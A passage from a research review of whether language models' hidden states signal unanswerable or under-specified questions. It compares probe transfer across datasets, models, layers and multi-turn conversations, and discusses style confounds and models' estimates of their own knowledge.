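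A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the hidden state for a question from dataset D is

h = m_D + yδ + noise

where m_D is the average state for answerable questions in that dataset, y is 1 for an unanswerable question and 0 for an answerable one, and δ is the change that missing information produces. The score is then

s = v̂ · m_D + y(v̂ · δ) + projected noise

The separation between the two kinds of question is v̂ · δ, which stays the same across datasets if δ does. But v̂ · m_D can change with other differences between the datasets, such as passage length or question style. A change in v̂ · m_D shifts all the scores in a dataset by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same but the best threshold changes. MuSiQue's answerable questions may score high because the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs, though nobody has tested this explanation.

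The ranking carries over only within each dataset. With Llama's SQuAD direction, 80% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions score above the SQuAD threshold, but so do 84% of MuSiQue's answerable ones. On a mixture of both datasets, the detector would often score an answerable question higher than an unanswerable one. No single threshold can fix this, so the user would have to know what kind of question each one was and apply the threshold for that kind.

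The models' own abstentions have the same problem. Lavi and colleagues report how well the models did when simply told to reply "unanswerable" where appropriate. The recall and macro-averaged F1 scores imply that Llama abstained on about 4% of SQuAD's answerable questions but 48% of MuSiQue's, and Gemma on about 3% and 24%. The models themselves seem to treat MuSiQue's questions as less answerable, whether or not they are, so the shift between datasets isn't just a flaw in how researchers read the hidden states.

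The same calculation suggests that the direction reveals little on SQuAD beyond what Llama already acts on. Llama's own abstentions correspond to an AUROC of about 0.92, and the direction's decisions to 0.91. The direction has higher recall, 80% compared with Llama's 57%, mainly because its threshold for abstaining is lower. The direction has a clear advantage only on RepLiQA, where the corresponding AUROCs are 0.99 for the direction and 0.96 for Llama.

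### The cost of resetting the threshold

Lavi and colleagues chose each new threshold using 800 questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable, but such labels may not be available for a new subject. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for them in *You Only Pass Once* by setting the threshold at the median score of the new dataset's questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy of a direction of the same kind then fell only slightly, from 82.5% on its own dataset to 80.2% outside it. Results were similar in two smaller Qwen models and in Mistral 7B.

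The median threshold works only because exactly half the questions in each dataset are unanswerable. If only 10% were, it would still flag half of the questions. Even with a perfect ranking, it would wrongly flag 44% of the answerable ones. Without labels, the method needs a good estimate of how often questions are unanswerable, which is hard to get for a new application.

Both teams reset the direction's threshold for new datasets but left their trained classifiers' thresholds fixed. Luo and colleagues compared the direction with two trained methods, one that adjusts the model's hidden states and one that adjusts its weights, which lost 16.4 and 22.2 points on new datasets. In Lavi and colleagues' comparison, the direction significantly beat the classifier in 21 of 24 transfers. The published rates for Llama at the original thresholds give a rough idea of what a fairer comparison would find.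 The classifier's average AUROC falls from about 0.93 on its own dataset to 0.84 elsewhere, and the direction's falls from 0.91 to 0.88. Training a classifier does seem to make the ranking transfer less well, but the effect is much smaller than the 30-point fall in recall suggests.

A new threshold can't help if a detector ranks questions wrongly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained pairs of probes on the same SQuAD questions. For the unanswerable questions, one probe was trained with passages that lacked the answer and the other with blank passages. After both were recalibrated on the same labelled questions, the probe trained with the real passages still had a higher AUROC, 0.947 against 0.923 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.934 against 0.904 in Gemma 2 9B. The probe trained with blank passages may partly be detecting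 whether there is any text, which doesn't help when the text is present but irrelevant.

The same team also tested thresholds on short scenarios that ended with either decisive evidence or an irrelevant sentence. They trained probes to distinguish scenarios with the evidence from scenarios with nothing added. On new scenarios, the probes ranked the version with evidence above the version with an irrelevant sentence almost perfectly. But with the threshold from training, their *balanced accuracy* (the average of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions) was only 0.64 in Qwen and 0.59 in Gemma. Choosing the threshold on other scenarios raised it to 0.90 and 0.92.

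Zhang and colleagues also found a shortcut in RepLiQA. A classifier given the question but not the document predicted whether the question was answerable with an AUROC of 0.98. High scores on RepLiQA are therefore weak evidence that a model has compared the question with the text. The transfer from RepLiQA to SQuAD is more informative, because simple classifiers based on words or text length performed close to chance on SQuAD. With a reset threshold, Llama's RepLiQA direction still flagged 82% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions and 19% of its answerable ones, a difference that a shortcut specific to RepLiQA couldn't explain.

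Some of the remaining errors come from the datasets. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of the direction's mistakes on SQuAD and Natural Questions and judged that the label was wrong in 26. Others were debatable. One SQuAD passage mentions an agent at a company called MCA, and the question asks who was a "MAC" agent. The label is "unanswerable", but a model could reasonably treat "MAC" as a typo. The team attributed 53 of the mistakes to the direction itself.

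### From missing passages to other grounds

In all four datasets, questions are unanswerable for the same reason, so these experiments can't show whether a detector trained on one kind of unanswerable question works on another. Lavi and colleagues therefore applied the same directions to SelfAware, which has questions that nobody can settle, and CREPE, which has questions from online forums that rest on false premises.

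| Direction from | SelfAware F1, original → reset threshold | CREPE F1, original → reset threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 57% → 74% | 46% → 62% |
| RepLiQA | 54% → 79% | 37% → 61% |
| Natural Questions | 57% → 74% | 43% → 60% |
| MuSiQue | 46% → 71% | 36% → 59% |

Resetting the threshold helped in every case, but the scores for unknown answers and false premises remained far apart. If these are macro-averages over equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, guessing would score 50%, and the directions would carry substantial information about unknown answers but only a little about false premises. This is plausible because checking a premise requires a different computation from searching a passage.

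The SelfAware result may reflect a direction shared by more than one ground, but Kamiński and colleagues could separate the dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions by vocabulary alone, with an AUROC of 0.94. This doesn't explain the result away, because the direction was derived from SQuAD and can't have learned SelfAware's vocabulary. The direction might still respond to something that goes with that vocabulary, such as the difference between asking for a fact and inviting speculation.

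### What sparse autoencoders find

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, where they asked whether the components that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model include a general signal for answerability.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few items from a very long list. It first converts the hidden state h into a list of *features* f, then uses the features to reconstruct h:

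f = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

The function σ sets small values to zero. Training adjusts W, b, D and c so that the reconstruction ĥ is close to h while few features are active at once. Each column of D is a direction in the space of hidden states, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as an error in code or a grammatical pattern. Training uses no labelled examples of these concepts, so if models have one general concept of an unanswerable question, it might appear among the features without being specified in advance.

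Heindrich and colleagues used existing autoencoders for Gemma 2, each with about 131,000 features, at layers 20 and 31. They searched for the individual features that best predicted answerability on 2,000 SQuAD questions, fitted a scale and cut-off for each, and applied them unchanged to other datasets. They did the same with ordinary linear probes on the hidden states. The other datasets covered several grounds:

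| Dataset | Unanswerable example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | "Where was the arrest?", when the passage says only that a suspect was arrested | A fact in the passage |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question paired with a passage that doesn't settle it | A fact in the passage |
| Equations | Values for n and u, followed by n × t | A quantity |
| Celebrities | The age of "Tania Scott", a randomly generated name, instead of the actor Gerard Butler | Knowledge about the person |

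On new SQuAD questions, the best features at layer 31 were right about 80% of the time and the linear probes about 90%. Results on other datasets varied widely. Several features and the probe did well on equations. A few features did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. Some features matched the probe on IDK, but the features selected on SQuAD did badly on BoolQ, even though questions in both datasets are unanswerable for the same reason, that the passage lacks the answer. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made most results considerably worse. The team suspects that BoolQ's data is lower quality, because its unanswerable questions were all made by pairing questions with the wrong passages.

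The linear probes were also unstable. Ten probes trained on different samples of SQuAD questions had very similar directions, but their accuracy on other datasets varied widely. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference, so wording alone doesn't explain the instability.

When the team searched each of the other datasets separately, they always found a feature with an accuracy above 80%. These were not the features that the SQuAD search had selected. Combining up to five of the SQuAD features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

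This looks like evidence for separate skills, but an autoencoder can split one general concept into several narrower features, as Heindrich and colleagues note. The features for missing quantities and missing passages might therefore be parts of one general signal. A search through 131,000 features can also turn up one that detects a superficial clue, such as a letter that first appears in the last equation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) raises a similar concern about features chosen by contrasting two sets of examples.

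### Do the two studies conflict?

Both studies trained linear classifiers on one dataset, applied them to others without changing the threshold, and found that they transferred unreliably. Their conclusions differ on whether a better method can find a signal that does transfer, but Heindrich and colleagues did not try the steps that worked for Lavi and colleagues.

Resetting the threshold is the most important of these. Heindrich and colleagues measured accuracy with a fixed cut-off, so a shift in the scores could look the same as a missing signal. Resetting the threshold raised the accuracy of Llama's SQuAD direction on MuSiQue from 57%, not much better than guessing, to 77%. The poor results on BoolQ and celebrities could also come from a shift in the scores, or the scores could rank the examples poorly. Computing AUROC on the same scores would show which explanation is right.

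The choice of layer is a less convincing explanation. Lavi and colleagues found their directions near the middle of each model, and Gemma 2's layer 20 is also near the middle. Yet Heindrich and colleagues generally got worse results there than at layer 31. The best layer may depend on the model or on how researchers select the direction.

Differences in where the model has to look for the answer can explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. A detector trained on passages that lack the answer might well fail on questions about celebrities, because the model has to check its memory instead of a text. But the detector failed on BoolQ, where the answer is missing from the passage just as in SQuAD, and several SQuAD features worked on equations, which have no passage to search.

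The prompts may matter more than either study suggests. Lavi and colleagues told their models to check whether the passage answered the question and to reply "unanswerable" if it didn't, then selected the direction that most encouraged this reply. Their selection score rises when a direction makes the reply more likely on any question, including answerable ones. When they added the direction at its highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Such a direction may reflect a decision to withhold an answer, which could transfer even if recognition of missing information doesn't. Heindrich and colleagues never mentioned abstaining in their prompts, so their detectors had less signal from such a decision and had to rely more on recognition.

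If that is the reason for the difference, the two sets of results fit the hypothesis that models recognize missing information separately in each domain but share one decision to withhold an answer. If the threshold explains the difference instead, the results fit a single signal just as well. Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by deriving one direction from SQuAD with the instruction to abstain and another without it, then measuring the AUROC of each on the equations, celebrities and BoolQ questions.

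## Where detectors transfer across six datasets and six models

Lavi and colleagues derived their directions from passages that lack the answer. These directions worked fairly well on questions nobody can settle and poorly on questions with false premises. But they tested only one dataset for each of those two grounds, so either result could reflect the dataset rather than the ground. Kamiński and colleagues used two datasets for each of three grounds, so they could compare transfer within a ground with transfer across grounds.

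### Two datasets for each ground

The team used two datasets for questions that leave out necessary information. SUM contains the maths problems from Shi and colleagues' training experiment, and UMWP contains school-level word problems. In one UMWP problem, Jack receives "some" emails in the morning, 5 in the afternoon and 8 in the evening, and the solver must work out how many more he received in the afternoon and evening than in the morning.

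The passages that leave out the answer come from SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. One MuSiQue question asks who succeeded the first president of Namibia. Answering it takes one paragraph that identifies the first president, Sam Nujoma, and another that names his successor. The unanswerable version lacks one of these paragraphs.

Kamiński's team used SelfAware and KUQ for questions nobody can answer. KUQ comes from *Knowledge of Knowledge*, and crowdworkers wrote its questions, such as "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" The team kept KUQ's questions about the future, unsolved problems, matters of opinion and hypothetical events, and left out those with false assumptions or ambiguous wording.

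The team took 600 questions from each dataset (568 from SUM), half of them unanswerable, and ran them through six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. For each model and dataset, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt and applied it unchanged to the other datasets. They measured AUROC, so a uniform shift in the scores, like the ones in Lavi and colleagues' experiment, couldn't lower the result.

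The team also set rules for interpreting its main results before producing them. Under the first rule, a model's signals count as *dissociated* if the probes' average AUROC on other datasets is 0.65 or lower, or at least 0.20 below their average on their own datasets. The team recorded this rule in its own version-control system 12 minutes before the first result, so outsiders have to trust that record. The team discloses that it amended one later rule before running the analysis.

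The two datasets for a ground are also similar in other ways. SUM and UMWP both consist of maths problems, and Shi and colleagues based SUM's five kinds of edit on UMWP's. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, report that 49% of UMWP's unanswerable problems have an ambiguous quantity, like Jack's emails, 32% lack a quantity and 11% describe something unrealistic. The two passage datasets are related too. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built the questions in *MuSiQue* by chaining simpler ones from five datasets, including SQuAD. Good transfer within a pair could therefore come partly from a shared subject or method of construction.

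### Transfer within and between grounds

Each model's probes averaged between 0.94 and 0.98 on new questions from the datasets they were trained on. The table shows the range of scores across the six models for probes tested on a different dataset.

| Datasets used for training and testing | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SUM and UMWP, in either direction | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD and MuSiQue, in either direction | 0.77–0.90 |
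| Maths and SQuAD, layer chosen using four datasets | 0.66–0.94 |
| Maths and SQuAD, layer chosen using six datasets | 0.38–0.94 |
| Maths and MuSiQue, layer chosen using six datasets | 0.17–0.90 |
| Trained on SelfAware, tested on SUM | 0.46–0.57 |
| Trained on KUQ, tested on SUM | 0.45–0.75 |

Detectors transferred within a ground in every model and in both directions. The passage result replicates Slobodkin and colleagues' 2023 finding, and the maths result extends *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, which showed that probes can detect answerability in reasoning models on maths problems.

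Transfer between maths and passages depends heavily on the model and the layer. For each model, the team chose the layer where probes did best on the datasets they were trained on, at first using SUM, UMWP, SQuAD and SelfAware. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ changed the chosen layer in three models, and the lowest transfer score between maths and SQuAD fell from 0.66 to 0.38.

An AUROC of 0.17 means that the probe usually ranks answerable questions above unanswerable ones. Reversing its scores would give 0.83, whereas a probe that found no signal would score about 0.5. The hidden states still differ along the probe's direction, but with the opposite sign in the new dataset.

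By the team's rule, four of the six models had dissociated signals on the original four datasets. Average transfer was between 0.72 and 0.83 in every model, so all four met the rule because their scores fell by at least 0.20. Two models were close to the cutoff. Model size doesn't explain the split, because only the larger Gemma model had dissociated signals, but only the smaller Qwen model did.

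The averages behind these conclusions include transfer between the two maths datasets. Without it, average transfer between grounds would still be roughly 0.67 to 0.85, depending on the model. If models had only separate skills, it should be close to 0.5. These averages fit a shared component plus specific ones better, but they combine strong transfer between some pairs with almost none between others.

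Poor transfer also doesn't prove that two grounds share no direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports on probes that detect truth and lies in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on one unusual kind of lie scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statement, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them. So there was a direction that worked for every kind, but training on a single kind had failed to find it.

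In a related test, Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on two grounds and tested them on the third. In Qwen3.6 27B, the probes scored 0.80 on maths, 0.94 on passages and 0.85 on questions nobody can answer. In Granite, they scored 0.67, 0.90 and 0.77. These figures are optimistic because the team used the test results to pick the best layer for each test. Even so, probes trained without any passages that lacked an answer detected such passages well, while probes trained on the other two grounds were worse at detecting missing information in maths.

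### When the wording gives the answer away

The clearest apparent separation is between maths problems and questions nobody can answer. Probes trained on SelfAware scored about 0.995 on that dataset but close to chance on SUM, the maths dataset. The obvious interpretation is that models represent "nobody knows" differently from "the problem leaves something out".

But vocabulary alone also separates SelfAware's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones. A classifier using only word counts, with rare words given more weight, reached an AUROC of 0.94 on SelfAware and did equally well on KUQ. When trained on either dataset, it scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other.

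It can do this because the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different places. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* says that SelfAware's unanswerable questions come from websites such as Quora, while its answerable ones come from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, which ask for facts found on Wikipedia. KUQ takes its answerable questions from the same three datasets and matches them to unanswerable ones by similarity of meaning, but a question about the best stock in 10 years still reads differently from a trivia question. KUQ therefore has the same problem and can't serve as a check on it.

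A probe trained on SelfAware could score 0.995 by detecting the style of the question. It would then score close to chance on SUM, where both versions of a problem have the same style. In a sample of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, about 10% were maths problems with too many unknown quantities. These may not help a probe on SUM, because none of SelfAware's answerable questions comes from a maths dataset, and the probe could learn that all maths problems are unanswerable.

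The word-count classifier fails on the paired datasets, scoring 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue, so success on these two datasets is much better evidence of recognizing insufficient information. The SUM score is probably below 0.5 because the training questions often included a nearly identical problem with the opposite label.

The same problem affects questions about events after a model's training ended. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), text features alone identified such questions with 94–95% accuracy, mainly from the year mentioned. A hidden-state probe added only 3 points.

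#### How a style cue can hide a shared signal

Suppose that being unanswerable shifts a SelfAware question's hidden state by a vector δ, and that coming from a website like Quora shifts it by γ, at right angles to δ. The two shifts always occur together, so the average difference between the classes is δ + γ, and a simple probe will follow that direction. In SUM, only δ separates the two versions of a problem. Along the probe's direction, their average scores differ by

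δ · (δ + γ) / |δ + γ| = |δ|² / √(|δ|² + |γ|²)

Suppose |δ| is 1.2, |γ| is 3.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Along the probe's direction, the classes are 3.7 apart in SelfAware, for an AUROC of 0.996, but only 0.39 apart in SUM, for an AUROC of 0.61. A probe that followed δ alone would have an AUROC of 0.80 on both. The probe does much worse on SUM because it mostly measures style, even though the model's signal for missing information is the same in both datasets.

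#### Removing the word cues

The team tried to remove these cues from the hidden states. For each question, let t be the list of weighted word counts and h the hidden state. The team fitted a linear map that predicts h from t, using only the training questions, and subtracted the prediction:

r = h − (Bt + b)

What remains, r, contains whatever word counts can't predict linearly. The team trained new probes on r and repeated the transfer tests.

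| Model | SelfAware → SUM, original | SelfAware → SUM, cues removed | SelfAware ↔ KUQ, cues removed | SelfAware → both maths sets, cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

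Transfer from SelfAware to SUM improved in every model, and in three it rose well above the team's cut-off of 0.65. Removing information from the hidden states made the detector better on maths, as we'd expect if style had been hiding a shared signal.

On SelfAware itself, the probes fell from about 0.995 to between 0.81 and 0.92, so they had relied partly on the wording. They also separated the questions that the word-count classifier got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

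The last two columns allow a more direct test of whether models represent unknown answers separately. If they do, a probe trained on SelfAware should do better on KUQ, whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason, than on maths. It did worse on KUQ in both Gemma models, better by only about 0.02 in three others, and clearly better only in Granite. The team also reports the comparison it had set in advance, between the KUQ scores and maths scores from before the cues were removed. All six models passed that more generous test.

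Correcting for words such as "will" and "in 10 years" may remove some real recognition, because those words are part of what makes a question about the future unanswerable. The correction may also leave stylistic cues that word counts miss, such as sentence structure. A dataset with matched wording would be better. For example, it could pair a question about the best-performing stock of the past 10 years with one about the next 10.

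Researchers can also test probes on questions whose wording points to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 94% accurate, compared with 83% for a word-count classifier. On misleading requests, accuracy fell to 60% for the probes and 39% for the classifier, so the probes were using more than the wording.

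### Layers and angles

Changing the layer can also remove the separation. On Qwen3.5, a KUQ probe scored 0.68 on SUM at layer 20 and 0.52 at layer 29. On Granite, a KUQ probe scored 0.71 at layer 26 and 0.59 at layer 31. In both models, only the earlier layer's score is above the team's cut-off for transfer.

The choice of layer can also make the separation look stronger. When the team chose each probe's layer using only that probe's training dataset, all six models counted as dissociated instead of four. None of these choices is obviously right, because they all favour a layer where answerability is easy to read within a dataset, and different grounds may have most in common at another layer.

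The later layers did worse in both Qwen3.5 and Granite. If models recognized each ground separately and then made a shared decision to withhold an answer, a KUQ probe might transfer better in those layers. But a model that is about to answer anyway has made no such decision for the probe to detect, so the result is only weak evidence against that hypothesis.

The team's third check compared the datasets' directions, again found by subtracting averages. The team measured the angle between the SelfAware direction and the plane defined by the maths and SQuAD directions, then subtracted the angle between the maths and SQuAD directions. The difference ranged from 5 to 16 degrees across the six models, so in every model the direction for questions nobody can answer was further from that plane than the other two directions were from each other.

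However, angles depend on how the space is scaled. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) are about 11 degrees apart, but dividing the first coordinate by 10 turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 90 degrees apart. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and the directions with the most variation can dominate an angle even if they have little to do with answerability.

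*Whitening* rescales the space so that hidden states vary equally in every direction:

h̃ = Σ^(−1/2) h

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the hidden states vary along each direction. After the team whitened the space, the differences of 5 to 16 degrees shrank to between −2.4 and +1.4 degrees. None was significantly positive, and three were significantly negative. Replacing SQuAD with MuSiQue also reversed the original result in both Gemma models, without any rescaling. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) treats whitening as one choice of coordinates among many, so the whitened angles aren't the true ones either. But a claim that models represent a ground separately is hard to defend if it holds in one coordinate system and disappears in another.

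For these reasons, Kamiński and colleagues call the separation unresolved. Their data don't show that questions nobody can answer share a representation with missing quantities in every model, and Granite is a possible exception. All six models had also been trained to follow instructions, and that training could have created some separation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred better between sycophancy and other kinds of untruth in base models, which lack that training, than in chat models.

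### Conversations that supply information gradually

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split ordinary tasks into pieces to simulate how people often give a chatbot details over several messages. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then explains in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. The 15 models tested did 39% worse on average than when they received the whole task at once. They often assumed missing details and tried to give a final answer too early.

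A detector could help in a conversation if it detected when the user had given enough information. Kamiński and colleagues tested this with 423 conversations about maths, short computer programs and turning records into sentences. Each user message reveals one requirement, in random order, and the task counts as unanswerable until all the essential requirements have appeared. In 21% of the conversations, the task becomes answerable before the last message, so the label doesn't depend only on whether the user has finished. The four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters replied to every message. The team then applied the probes trained on single questions to the hidden state after each of the 1,661 user messages.

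The probes failed on conversations. At the middle and late layers, where they work best on single questions, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models. The best scores, 0.77 to 0.85, came from the first one or two layers, where the model has done little processing beyond the words themselves. In 74–98% of conversations, the probes indicated too early that there was enough information, by an average of 1.3 to 2.3 messages.

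Scores below 0.5 mean that the probes' signal for missing information tended to rise as the information arrived. One possible reason is the kind of shift that moved the best threshold between reading-comprehension datasets. In a conversation, the average signal could shift as text accumulates, while the task also becomes more answerable, so comparing signals across messages would mix the two changes. Leaving the model's own replies out of that text raised Granite's best score only from 0.79 to 0.83, so the replies don't explain much.

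Training new probes on conversations gave much better results, with an AUROC of about 0.93 in each model. But tasks are more likely to be answerable later in a conversation, and a score based only on each message's position in the conversation also reached 0.93. The team therefore compared messages at the same position, such as all the third messages. The probes then averaged 0.79 to 0.81 across the second, third and fourth messages, while a classifier using only word counts from the user's messages scored 0.79. The hidden states contain information about whether the task is answerable, but the probes may be using only information already available from the words.

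*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes that predict whether a model's response is correct. The probes could predict correctness within each dataset, but the relationship between correctness and the hidden states changed between datasets, especially those with long responses. In the conversations, the direction for missing information was likewise 57 to 81 degrees from every direction found with single questions.

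Some of the early signals may be reasonable. In one conversation, the task is to work out how much Maria raises by baking 6 trays of 12 muffins and selling them for $2 each. After those three facts, $144 looks like a complete answer. The conversation is still labeled as missing information at that point, because a later message explains that she donates a quarter of the muffins, which lowers the total to $108. The phrase "the muffins I do sell" in the third message hints at this, but a model can't always know that another condition is coming. This could justify a signal that comes one message early, but in every model the signals came more than one message early on average.

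This failure shows that detectors may not transfer even when information is insufficient for the same reason. In both the single maths problems and the conversations, the user has left out something the task requires. The maths probes transferred to conversations better than the others, and the probes for questions nobody can answer did worst, so the reason or the subject still made some difference. But the change from one message to several was enough to make detectors unreliable, and the team had to train new probes on conversations to test one as a working safeguard in dialogue.

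## Whether a model knows what it has in memory

The question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" is complete, and a web search would answer it. A language model without web access can answer it only if it learned the fact in training. If it didn't, it has to detect that its memory lacks the answer, with no flaw in the question to notice and no passage to check. That may or may not be the same ability as noticing that a maths problem lacks a quantity.

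### Predicting "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. They took questions from TriviaQA and sampled 30 answers to each from models with up to 52 billion parameters. They then added an output to each model and fine-tuned the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be right. They called this output P(IK), the probability that "I know".

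The team trained one version only on trivia and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, writing short Python functions, and LAMBADA, where the model completes a passage from a story. The table gives results for the largest model. Here, AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. The Brier score measures errors in the probabilities themselves:

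B = average of (p − y)²

where p is P(IK), and y is 1 if the model usually answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and setting p to 0.5 for every question would score 0.25.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
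| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K, maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its probabilities were much less accurate than those of a version whose training included arithmetic. On new tasks, P(IK) was mostly too low, which resembles the shifted thresholds of reading-comprehension detectors. The good ranking may not require much self-knowledge, though, because sums with larger numbers are visibly harder.

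On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for nearly every passage, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 from always giving 50%. P(IK) also ranked the passages poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.606, so raising all the probabilities would not have fixed the problem.

Neither version was trained on GSM8K, but AUROC on it rose from 0.624 to 0.752 with the broader training. Some of this gain may come from the arithmetic in the training mix. Calibration also improved, although the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

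Calibration is often easier to fix than discrimination. Kadavath and colleagues also tested chat models trained on human feedback, whose confidence in multiple-choice answers was poorly calibrated. Dividing the models' raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed the problem on three tests.

### Supplying the missing fact

P(IK) for the question about the rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when the team put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Supplying each question's reference article also raised P(IK) on average across TriviaQA, with a larger increase for short articles, where the answer is presumably easier to find. The training had used only questions without articles.

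P(IK) was trained to reflect what the model remembered, but it also changed when the model was given the article, which suggests that it measured more than the contents of memory. This is the most direct link between memory and supplied information.

An article might raise the score even if it doesn't help. The team partly tested this in a related experiment by adding hints to GSM8K problems. P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of a correct hint. Hints that led to a wrong answer still raised P(IK), but by less, and hints written for a different problem lowered it. The model was therefore responding to the content of the added text. However, this comparison used the version trained on four tasks, including LAMBADA, where the passage contains much of the necessary information.

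A hint from another problem is much easier to recognize as useless than an article on the right topic that doesn't contain the answer. Articles like this, similar to the passages in SQuAD 2.0, would be a harder test. For example, P(IK) should stay near 18% if an article about the rodeo hall of fame doesn't mention the state.

Even a good result on that test would not show that recognition is a single capability. A model could check its memory and the article in unrelated ways, then combine the results into P(IK), its estimated chance of success. This is like the hypothesis of separate recognition with a shared decision to withhold, except that the shared step estimates whether the model can answer.

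### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model could predict its own mistakes without any access to what it remembers, by recognizing obscure questions that are hard for most models. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. A's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 46.3% on the 650 questions that only A got right and 40.8% on the 826 that only B got right. B's averages were 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on A's. Each model's estimates therefore contained some information specific to that model, but the difference was only about 6 points.

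In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found even less that was specific to a model. They used about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets to train six models, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, to estimate whether a proposed answer was correct. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well. These estimates differ from P(IK) because the model sees the proposed answer as well as the question.

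The estimates carried over to new subjects. They worked about as well in social science as in other subjects, even though the training data contained almost no social science. A small classifier reading the unmodified model's hidden states did not transfer well from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones, but training that also adjusted the model's weights did.

The team then checked what the estimates were based on. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so a model could learn only which questions tended to be answered correctly. A model trained this way did about as well as the classifier on unmodified hidden states, though clearly worse than one trained with the real answers. In another test, Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes better than LLaMA-2 7B predicted its own.

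Mistral can't inspect LLaMA's memory, so this is hard to call knowledge of one's own memory. But the two models probably learned from similar text, so a fact missing from one is likely to be missing from the other. Mistral could therefore have used what it doesn't know to estimate what LLaMA doesn't know. The experiment shows that good estimates don't require self-knowledge, but it doesn't show that models have none.

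Kapoor and colleagues also applied the trained estimates to SelfAware. The models' confidence on its unanswerable questions was lower than with prompting alone. This looks like transfer from facts a model hasn't learned to questions nobody can answer, but the models may have reacted to the questions' style, since Kamiński and colleagues found that vocabulary alone nearly separates SelfAware's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones.

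One detail of the training again shows that calibration and discrimination can change separately. The team added a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those it made before training. The penalty reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.702 to 0.716.

### Several signals for error

P(IK) came from fine-tuning a whole model, which can create a general signal that wasn't there before. Probes on an unmodified model give a better idea of what it already represents. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect errors in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The ten datasets they used covered factual recall, maths, common sense, reading comprehension and the sentiment of film reviews.

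The probes worked best on the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In Mistral 7B Instruct, the AUROC for maths problems was 0.92 at that position, compared with 0.72 at the end of the question. All the maths problems were answerable ones from UMWP. The probes detect wrong answers and were not trained to detect missing information.

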